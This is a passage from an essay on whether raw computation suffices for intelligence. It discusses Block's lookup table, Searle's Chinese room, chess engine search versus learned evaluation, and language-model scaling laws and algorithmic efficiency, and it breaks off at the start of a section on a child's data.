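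Block replied that the table's size does not matter, because he was refuting a definition and for that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is right about definitions, but a table that need not be buildable is a poor guide to machines that someone might actually build. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011), which also gives the limit of 10^122 bits, explains why size matters for those machines.

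Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, argues that because a large enough finite table could talk like a person, no theorem about what computers can calculate in principle could show that they can't. Anyone who thinks machines can never pass the Turing test must therefore argue that every program able to pass it would need impossible resources, as the table does. Nobody has shown this, and Aaronson sees little hope of proving it with present mathematics, even if it is true.

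His other lesson concerns what a smaller program would have to contain. For example, a table of the products of every pair of 20-digit numbers would have about 10^40 entries. The method that children learn at school gives the same answers and fits on a page, because the same few rules work for every digit. The table doesn't use this regularity and would be no bigger if its entries were random numbers of the same length. Aaronson reports that several critics of Searle apply similar reasoning to conversation. To explain how a compact program could talk like a person, they say, we would have to suppose that it had representations of abstract concepts and some capacity to learn and reason. Aaronson finds the argument very interesting but declines to conclude that being compact would make a program conscious.

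His caution seems right, since a pocket calculator multiplies by a compact method and nobody thinks it has a mind. Compactness shows that a program exploits some structure in its task, but the amount of structure depends on how demanding the task is. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. It fooled people for a while, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A short program can therefore pass a short, friendly test using very simple rules.

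The table also moves the work to an earlier stage. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that enough memory can reduce computing or inferring to a minimum. But someone still has to think of all the replies. If the programmers wrote another program to fill in the table, the question would be whether that program was intelligent. The compact program may also depend on earlier work. Aaronson mentions the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program for human conversation might exist but take an impossible amount of computation to find. In that case, we could infer almost nothing about the hardware needed to discover a mind from the hardware needed to run one.

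The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid the exponential growth of search, in which every further step multiplies the work. Adding this requirement to the definition of intelligence would exclude the table. Block objected that human brains may only postpone this growth for long enough to be useful, so a strict version of the requirement would exclude people too. He also pointed out that anyone who adds it accepts his main claim, because it judges a system by how it reaches its answers. This is awkward for the idea that intelligence amounts to processing, because a bigger table would process and store more than a compact program that gives the same replies, yet the program is a much better candidate for intelligence.

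### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, went further than Block by arguing that no program is sufficient for understanding. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a restaurant serves a man a burnt hamburger and he storms out without paying. Schank's program could use general information about restaurants to answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although this is not stated in the story. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story. Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind.

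He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and they identify the symbols only by shape. Without his knowing it, the symbols that come in are stories and questions, and those he hands out are answers. Searle grants that the rules are so good, and his practice so thorough, that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He then reasons:

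1. If running the right program were sufficient for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's.
3. He understands no Chinese.
4. So running a program is not sufficient for understanding.

The best-known objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, denies the first premise. Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. The whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not, just as a Chinese speaker understands it even though no single neuron in her head does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the objection is that the thought experiment focuses on the wrong agent.

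Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and walk outside. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that any of the symbols referred to hamburgers. A defender can say his head now holds two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle thought this absurd. He said the only reason to believe in the second system was that it gave the right answers, and whether right answers were enough to show understanding was the point in dispute. If they were enough, he said, we might have to credit stomachs with understanding, since one can also describe digestion as information processing.

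Searle's answer doesn't fix the argument. A computer can simulate a different computer, and the simulated machine can open files that the host's own software cannot read, even though it is entirely inside the host. Similarly, Searle's failure to understand Chinese doesn't imply that nothing running in his head understands it. The systems reply shows only that the thought experiment leaves open whether the system understands Chinese.

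Searle did not think that simulating the brain in more detail would produce understanding. In another objection to his argument, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and had the man open and close valves according to the rules to produce answers in Chinese. He said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the system would reproduce only the pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to cause mental states. He said that machines can obviously think, since people are machines of a kind, and considered whether other materials could have the same power a question for experiments.

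The stories of the valves and the rule book rely on our intuition that nothing so simple could amount to understanding. The number of steps involved should make us less confident in that intuition. Carlsmith's best guess is that matching the brain takes about 10^15 operations per second. At one operation a second, a man would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of a Chinese speaker's thought. Nobody has experience with such a process, so we can't judge from experience what it could or couldn't produce.

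The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland illustrated the danger with a parody in *Could a machine think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990). A man waves a magnet in a dark room. According to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves, yet the room stays dark. A critic in the 1860s might have concluded that electricity and magnetism could never be sufficient for light. The critic would have been wrong, because the magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light, but their frequency is far too low and they are too weak for anyone to see. If the man waved the magnet three times a second, the wavelength would be about 100,000 kilometres, and he would have to wave it some hundred trillion times faster to produce visible red light.

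Searle rejected the comparison in the same issue of Scientific American (1990). Electromagnetic waves have physical effects of their own, whereas symbols, in his view, have none beyond producing the next step of the program. But a running program is also a physical process, and its electric currents or water pipes have effects too. The two sides disagree about whether the right arrangement of such events can produce understanding. The parody shows that a slow, simple version of a process is a bad guide to what the process can do, but it cannot show that computation resembles magnetism in this respect. Physicists accepted Maxwell's theory because it predicted the speed of light and other things they could measure, and no theory of understanding has had comparable success. The Churchlands themselves doubted that passing the Turing test was enough for a mind, and put more hope in machines organised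 like brains than in machines that follow rules one at a time.

If Searle's argument is sound, it holds at any scale. A faster man, a longer rule book or a million rooms working together would still only match symbols by their shapes. The argument therefore contradicts the claim that enough computation produces understanding, if understanding means more than performance. Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a person's, so no test score could count against his argument, and it gives no reason to expect low scores.

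The same holds for self-improvement. Suppose people outside the room requested the design of a better computer, and the rules were good enough to produce one. An engineer could build the computer and install a faster version of the room's program on it, whether or not anything in the room understood the design. Good's argument requires machines that produce better designs than people do, and Searle's conclusion is compatible with such machines. A lack of good enough rules could prevent them, but Searle assumes that the man has whatever rules he needs.

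## Chess programs: positions searched per second and playing strength

In chess, researchers can measure how much a program processes and how well it performs, rather than assuming a mind's speed and the quality of its rules, as in a thought experiment. A program's search rate is the number of positions it examines per second, and its Elo rating summarises its results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points above should score about 91 per cent. Ratings from separate pools of players, such as people on a website and programs in a tournament, are hard to compare.

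### Searching the tree

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, each of those has about 30 replies, and so on. A program searches this tree but can rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and uses an evaluation function to estimate who is winning. Traditionally, people chose the features to evaluate, such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king, and the program combined them into a weighted score. The program then works backwards from these estimates, assuming that each side will choose its best move.

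Deep Blue averaged about 126 million positions per second in its 1997 match against Kasparov, or about 23 billion positions in a three-minute move. If it had examined every continuation, it would have searched only seven half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn). But Deep Blue used alpha-beta search, which abandons a line once the program can prove that it has a better alternative. Suppose the program has found a safe move, then finds that another move would lose its queen to one of the opponent's 30 possible replies. It can ignore the other 29 because one such reply is enough to reject the move.

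If a program always examined the best moves first, alpha-beta search would let it look about 13 half-moves ahead by searching 23 billion positions. It would choose the same move as a full search to that depth, which would take about 700 million times as many positions. Even Deep Blue, the standard example of brute force, depended on alpha-beta search, and no realistic increase in speed could have replaced it.

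### How AlphaZero won with fewer positions

AlphaZero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a free program that had won the 2016 computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It scored 57 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 50 Elo points, although it examined only a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish.

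People examine far fewer positions still. According to VentureBeat, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at about 100 positions per decision. An article on DeepMind's website, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), put the number in the hundreds.

| Player | Positions per second | Positions in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million | 23 billion |
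| Stockfish, 2016 version | 60 million | 11 billion |
| AlphaZero | 60,000 | 11 million |
| Grandmaster | Less than 1 | About 100 |

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3½ points to 2½, despite examining perhaps 200 million times as many positions.

AlphaZero could manage with fewer positions than Stockfish because it chose them better. Instead of a handmade evaluation, it uses a neural network with two outputs: a probability for each legal move, which reflects how promising the move looks, and an estimate of the game's result. These outputs direct the search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a small program of the same design. At each position in the tree, its search follows the move with the highest value of

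Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result the search has found after that move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the position. The constant c, which Braun sets to 1.5, controls how much the search explores.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and spent 80 of those visits on a favourite move with a probability of 0.6. The second term for that move is now only 0.11. Another move with a probability of 0.3 and 5 visits gets 0.75, so the search tries it next unless the favourite's average result is more than 0.64 higher. An untried move with a probability of one in a thousand gets 0.015, and the search will probably not try it.

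AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but did far more calculation on each one. Stockfish spent roughly two thousand processor cycles per position, while AlphaZero ran its whole network. AlphaZero's match computer had four AI chips, each capable of up to 92 trillion simple operations per second, which allowed up to 6 billion operations per position. During training, 5,000 such chips generated practice games for nine hours, which would have taken one chip about five years. AlphaZero's victory shows that search rate is a poor measure of playing strength. It is not evidence that a good method needs little computation, because AlphaZero almost certainly used more compute than Stockfish.

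Search remained important even with a good network. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time but lost with a thirtieth, chess24 reported. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported an earlier test in which extra thinking time improved AlphaZero's play more than Stockfish's. How much a program gains from more processing therefore depends on its method.

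### Playing without search

Another DeepMind team tried to do without search during play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning for every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days, or about 24 years, to produce the resulting 15.3 billion estimates.

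The team then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It plays by rating each legal move and picking the one with the highest rating, without exploring the opponent's replies. It solved 95.4 per cent of a set of chess puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

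The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. One of their explanations is that people resign hopeless positions while programs play on, which may have hurt the network because it had trouble finishing games it was winning. It gave all its winning moves nearly the same score and could switch from one plan to another. When its best five moves all looked certain to win, the team let Stockfish choose among them, so a searching engine did help in some endings. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind because nobody has tested them in slow, classical games.

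Training had stored the results of Stockfish's earlier searches in the network. This resembles Block's look-up machine, whose programmers thought of all its replies in advance, except that the network can also handle positions nobody has labelled. In a tournament among programs, the network had a rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish with the time limit used for labelling. Enlarging the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but doubling that size added only about 40 more. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether further enlargement would close the gap with Stockfish.

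Playing without search also took a lot of computation. The network does about 1.3 trillion operations to rate 30 moves, by the usual rule of two operations per parameter for each of the 79 symbols in its input. Stockfish needs about a second and a half to analyse the same moves on an ordinary processor, and almost certainly does much less calculation.

In the same tournament, running a few hundred well-chosen simulations before each move added more than 400 rating points to each of two networks that already judged positions well. AlphaZero's network rated 1992 when it relied only on its estimates of the result, and 2470 when it ran 400 simulations before each move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, rose from 2418 to 2858.

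More recent programs still combine search and evaluation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) explains that Stockfish now uses a neural network for evaluation alongside alpha-beta search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a transformer with 191 million parameters that learned from Leela Chess Zero and plays without search. When its developers ran it in the full Leela program with search, the combination outperformed fields that included Stockfish in several elite tournaments.

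### What faster hardware is worth

Chess programs improved through both faster computers and better software, so separating the two contributions requires running old programs on new hardware and new programs at old speeds. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano (2021) offered prizes for such experiments because he wanted to know how easily software can improve, which would affect the speed of an intelligence explosion.

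*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (hippke, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports matches between the 2016 version of Stockfish and copies of itself whose thinking time was repeatedly halved, down to the speeds of much older computers. In each row below, the program could search a sixteenth as many positions as in the row above.

| Positions per move | Elo rating | Points lost |
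|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

A sixteenfold increase in processing added about nine times as many points at the bottom of the table as at the top. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because hippke played only 100 games at some levels. Matches between copies of one program also tend to exaggerate differences in strength. The point at which gains shrink varies by program. Houdini 3, an older program, kept gaining 70 points or more per doubling until about 4 million positions a move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish.

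Braun's program shows the same pattern with a neural network. Its rating was 1,658 without search and 2,456 with 100 searches per move. Further tenfold increases brought smaller gains of 469, 189 and 137 points, for a final rating of 3,251 at 100,000 searches. Some of the slowdown may have occurred because the program ran several searches in parallel at the two largest budgets, and each had to choose its path before the others reported their results. The game itself probably limits the gains too. Experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so two very strong players will draw most of their games, and extra processing has fewer losses to turn into draws or wins.

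By hippke's estimate, the 2016 Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer. Home computers running the programs of their own time did not reach that level until about 2006. An earlier post, *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020), gave the date for Stockfish as 1994. In the ratings above, Kasparov's 2860 corresponds to fewer than 100,000 positions per move, while Deep Blue used over 200,000 times as many. The ratio is rough because human and program ratings come from different pools of players, but an error of a hundred points would change it by only about a factor of two.

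Faster hardware did much less for old programs. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13. About 200 times as much processing as it originally had raised Rebel's rating from 2415 to 2689, an average of 36 points per doubling. Rebel was still 941 points behind Stockfish, with 18 draws and no wins in 1,911 games. At 36 points per doubling, it would need about 26 more doublings, or some 70 million times as much processing, to catch up, and more than that if returns diminished.

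Over shorter periods, faster hardware can more easily make up for older software. Stockfish 3, from 2013, could match Stockfish 13, from 2021, with about 32 times the processing. Computers became about eight times faster in those years, enough to close about half the gap. Over the 25 years since Rebel, faster hardware could close 23 per cent of the gap. As hippke points out, hardware's share of the progress is not a fixed percentage, because each further doubling of processing adds fewer rating points.

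These shares probably understate what processing contributed. Stockfish's developers test a change to the program by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on 1994 computers. Some of the improvement that hippke counts as software therefore depended on faster hardware during development.

### Why self-play is not recursive

Rebel and the older versions of Stockfish improved because people rewrote them. AlphaZero improved by playing itself, starting from random settings and repeating a cycle:

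1. The current network plays games against itself, with search choosing the moves.
2. When a game ends, the rules determine whether it is a win, a loss or a draw.
3. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's preferences, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
4. The adjusted network guides the search in later games.

The cycle works because search usually chooses better moves than the network would on its own. In Braun's example, the network gives a high rating to a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply and selects a safer move. Training then raises the network's initial rating of the safer move, so the next search can explore other possibilities. A network trained only on another program's labels lacks this advantage, and Ruoss and colleagues think it is unlikely to play much better than that program.

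AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Its training took about 44 million games in all, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish fewer than 200,000. Chollet judges a learner's efficiency by how much experience it needs, and by that standard AlphaZero learned very inefficiently. It reached its level in hours only because thousands of chips were playing at once.

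AlphaZero's self-play fits a loose definition of recursive self-improvement, because each improvement in its play produced better training examples, which helped it to improve again. But the program did not get better at learning from those examples. DeepMind's researchers had fixed the network's design, the training formula and the search method before the first game, and nothing AlphaZero learned about chess could change them.

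AlphaZero couldn't use its skill at chess to design a better learner either, because it could only choose moves and estimate results. The researchers had to train new networks from random settings even for shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Braun did the design work on a chess program, comparing ways to divide up the search, choose past positions to learn from and make the network run faster. Several changes improved one part of the system without making it play better. Good's argument requires a machine that can do this kind of design work itself.

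Self-play also had a perfect evaluator, which is rare outside games. The rules of chess determine the result of every finished game immediately and without error, so AlphaZero could learn from millions of results without anyone checking them.

Miłosz and colleagues show how much the choice of evaluator matters. They further trained a strong network that plays without search, using self-play. About two thousand training steps raised its puzzle score from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent but left its playing strength about the same or slightly higher. A copy trained only on puzzles improved the most at solving them but lost about 260 Elo points in games.

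## Language models: what more data and computation bought

AlphaZero produced its own training data and got the result of every game from the rules of chess, whereas a language model gets its right answers from text that people have already written. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, the model receives the start of a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, so developers can use as much of it as they can collect and afford to process. Language models therefore offer the strongest evidence that more data and computation make a better system.

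### The scaling law

Developers measure a model's prediction error by its loss, which is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/7 would have a loss of about 1.95.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a scaling law to the results:

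L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never completely predictable.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A and a are constants fitted to the results.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text. B and b are also fitted constants.

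The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations, because each parameter needs two operations per token to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. The table compares a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with one that has ten times as many parameters and is trained on ten times as many tokens, which takes 100 times the compute.

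| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

When compute increases a hundredfold, the average chance a model gives to the right token rises from about one in seven to one in six. The gain is small partly because no model can get its loss below E. The part of the loss above E falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12, and another hundredfold increase would roughly halve it again.

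More data alone would not be enough. The formula gives a loss of 1.77 with 70 billion parameters and unlimited text, and 1.85 with unlimited parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Both figures are extrapolations. So is the 1.81 in the table, which is for a model with 700 billion parameters, over forty times the size of the largest one Hoffmann and colleagues used for the fit.

The published constants were also slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots on a graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. Much of the poor fit came from rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28, and the program that fitted the constants had also stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. With these, the two losses in the example are 1.97 and 1.89, so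 the hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12, though the part above E still falls by more than half.

Hoffmann and colleagues' main advice still held after the correction. They had recommended increasing parameters and data in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. The corrected formula agrees with that ratio, whereas the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the advice.

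### From lower loss to greater ability

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that had trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher.

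Small drops in loss can accompany large gains in ability because the loss is an average over every token. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase, and others are almost impossible, such as a stranger's surname. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a sum, and a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. The model has learned to add, but this lowers its average loss by only 0.045.

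Small improvements in accuracy per step also make a large difference on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete a twenty-step task about once in a hundred attempts. At 95 per cent, it will succeed more than a third of the time.

Steady progress can also look sudden on a single benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They assumed that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Scores stay near zero while the questions are much too hard, climb steeply when capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, and flatten out near 100 per cent. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

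Ho and colleagues expected each tenfold increase in compute to raise capability by the same amount within a family of models that shared a training method. Based on their average slope, a hundredfold increase would raise capability by about 0.77 units, roughly three-quarters of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65). The slope comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the estimated gain would range from about 0.55 to 0.9 units depending on which family was used.

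The scaling law predicts only loss, and a loss of 1.81 does not show whether a model can write a working program or find a mistake in a proof. Loss also depends on the text, so Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, could not use it to compare models trained on different collections and tested the models' abilities instead. Forecasting what a larger model will be able to do requires fitting a second relation between loss or compute and test scores, and that relation may change for a new task or training method.

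### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

The AI researcher Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that methods able to use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. He described a pattern in four stages:

1. Researchers build what they know about a task into their programs.
2. The programs improve in the short term, and the researchers find the work satisfying.
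3. In the long run, progress levels off, because the hand-built knowledge gets in the way.
4. Someone else makes a breakthrough with a general method and far more computation.

Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it has a growing advantage. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning. His examples include Deep Blue's search, self-play in Go, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

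Sutton's argument is about which methods to choose. He wanted researchers to build in the means of discovering things, and he did not claim that computation works without a method. His lesson is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because many general methods use a lot of computation but only some produce results that justify it.

The scaling hypothesis goes further and holds that existing methods, chiefly training large neural networks to predict, will reach human-level intelligence given enough parameters, data and compute. This is the most serious version of the claim that processing is enough for intelligence, because it specifies the kind of processing.

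There is good evidence that scale accounts for much of the progress so far. OpenAI gave each new generation up to GPT-4 about 100 times the training compute of the last. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to an almost 5,000-fold increase in training compute, while technical improvements shared across the industry multiplied efficiency by only 7.5. But it also found that developers' own techniques could change the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of up to 61. The choice of methods therefore makes a large difference, even though developers across the industry train similar networks.

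### How GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after pre-training it with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated the effect of scale from Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that GPT-4.5 improved about as much as that trend predicted, or slightly more. OpenAI was still disappointed, according to Josh You of Epoch AI. He told the news site Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed the company considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

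GPT-5 followed in August. If OpenAI had kept to its usual hundredfold increase over GPT-4, pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact amounts are uncertain. GPT-5 still scored higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, with 2.65 to GPT-4.5's 2.09, which is about as much as the best models usually gain in a year.

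The difference came mostly from post-training, the further training that a model receives after it has learned to predict text. The new techniques used reinforcement learning, which works roughly as follows for problems with checkable answers:

1. The model writes many attempts at a problem in mathematics or programming.
2. An evaluator, such as an answer key or a test suite, marks each attempt.
3. Training makes the kinds of steps found in successful attempts more probable, and those in failed attempts less so.
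4. The process repeats with new problems.

Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They can break a problem into parts, detect a mistake and try another approach. Longer chains use more computation at inference, which accounts for part of the improvement. AlphaZero similarly played better when it searched longer before each move. Reasoning models also did much better than their predecessors on Chollet's ARC-AGI tests.

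To illustrate the saving with rough costs, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, OpenAI could have reached the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The saving in pre-training is about tenfold and depends on the benchmark. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, computing power for experiments and good post-training data to do so before its competitors moved ahead.

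GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute, so more compute does not always produce a more capable model. But the comparison does not show that scaling had stopped working. Epoch AI reported that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, so OpenAI was still scaling, but in post-training, where each dollar improved the model more. Reinforcement learning also depends on pre-training, because a model that never produces a successful attempt receives no reward to learn from.

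Counting only the final training run leaves out the compute used to find the new method. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected the saving in training compute to be temporary, because post-training was growing fast enough to match the rest of the training compute within about a year. It expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

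### How much better methods save

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles when the same result takes half the compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of its yearly growth that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60.

Estimates of how quickly language models come to need less compute differ partly because researchers hold different things fixed. In 2024 Anson Ho and others compared how well 231 language models predicted text, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months for that estimate. Cunningham and colleagues report that matching the loss of GPT-2, a model from 2019, took 700 times less compute by 2026. Ho and colleagues' later estimate uses their scale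 of capability and is higher, but much less certain.

Other researchers have trained small models with old and new methods to find out which changes produced the savings. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues concentrated on the network's design and training in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Patel and Han varied both the design and the training text.

| Estimate | What it measures | Compute needed for the same result falls each year by a factor of |
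|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's loss, 2019 to 2026 | About 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, extrapolated from small models to large ones, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Ten fairly easy benchmarks, small models only, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6 |

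The 2024 estimate implied that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small transformer at a time, most changes saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together suggested a 21.7-fold efficiency gain over the older type of network, but a model with all the changes gained only 7.9-fold. Even including other researchers' estimates for improvements that Gundlach's team had not tested, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

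They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that most language researchers used before 2017, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continued to the scale of a typical notable model of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, switching to an early transformer would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute between parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues advised would reduce it by another factor of 3.7, and all the other changes together by only 2.6, for a total factor of about 3,360.

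On this account, the contributions of ideas and compute can't be cleanly separated. The transformer brought a gain of a factor of 8 on a small computer and hundreds on a large one. Most of that gain would never have appeared without the growth in compute, which would itself have achieved much less had the transformer not existed. LSTMs are also general learning methods that can use more computation, so being general in Sutton's sense did not guarantee that a method would use it well. A laboratory with little compute may discard a valuable idea because it shows hardly any benefit in a small test.

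The choice of baseline can also create or remove apparent progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine modern models that keep one fixed design and grow larger every year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs of matching performance grows by 63 per cent a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of two.

The factor of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the factor considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers but very little time on large LSTMs, so better training settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

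Patel and Han found that better training text mattered more than better model designs. They trained models on combinations of designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The newest collection reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers were filtering a much larger part of the web with programs trained to recognise the most useful text.

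The Pile, which includes patents and parliamentary debates, did worse than the 2019 web pages despite being larger and more varied, probably because little of the additional material helped with these tests. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb poorer text. They also think new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure. Filtering is also limited to text that already exists. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that shortages of data will slow self-improving AI without stopping it.

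### A child's data and a model's data

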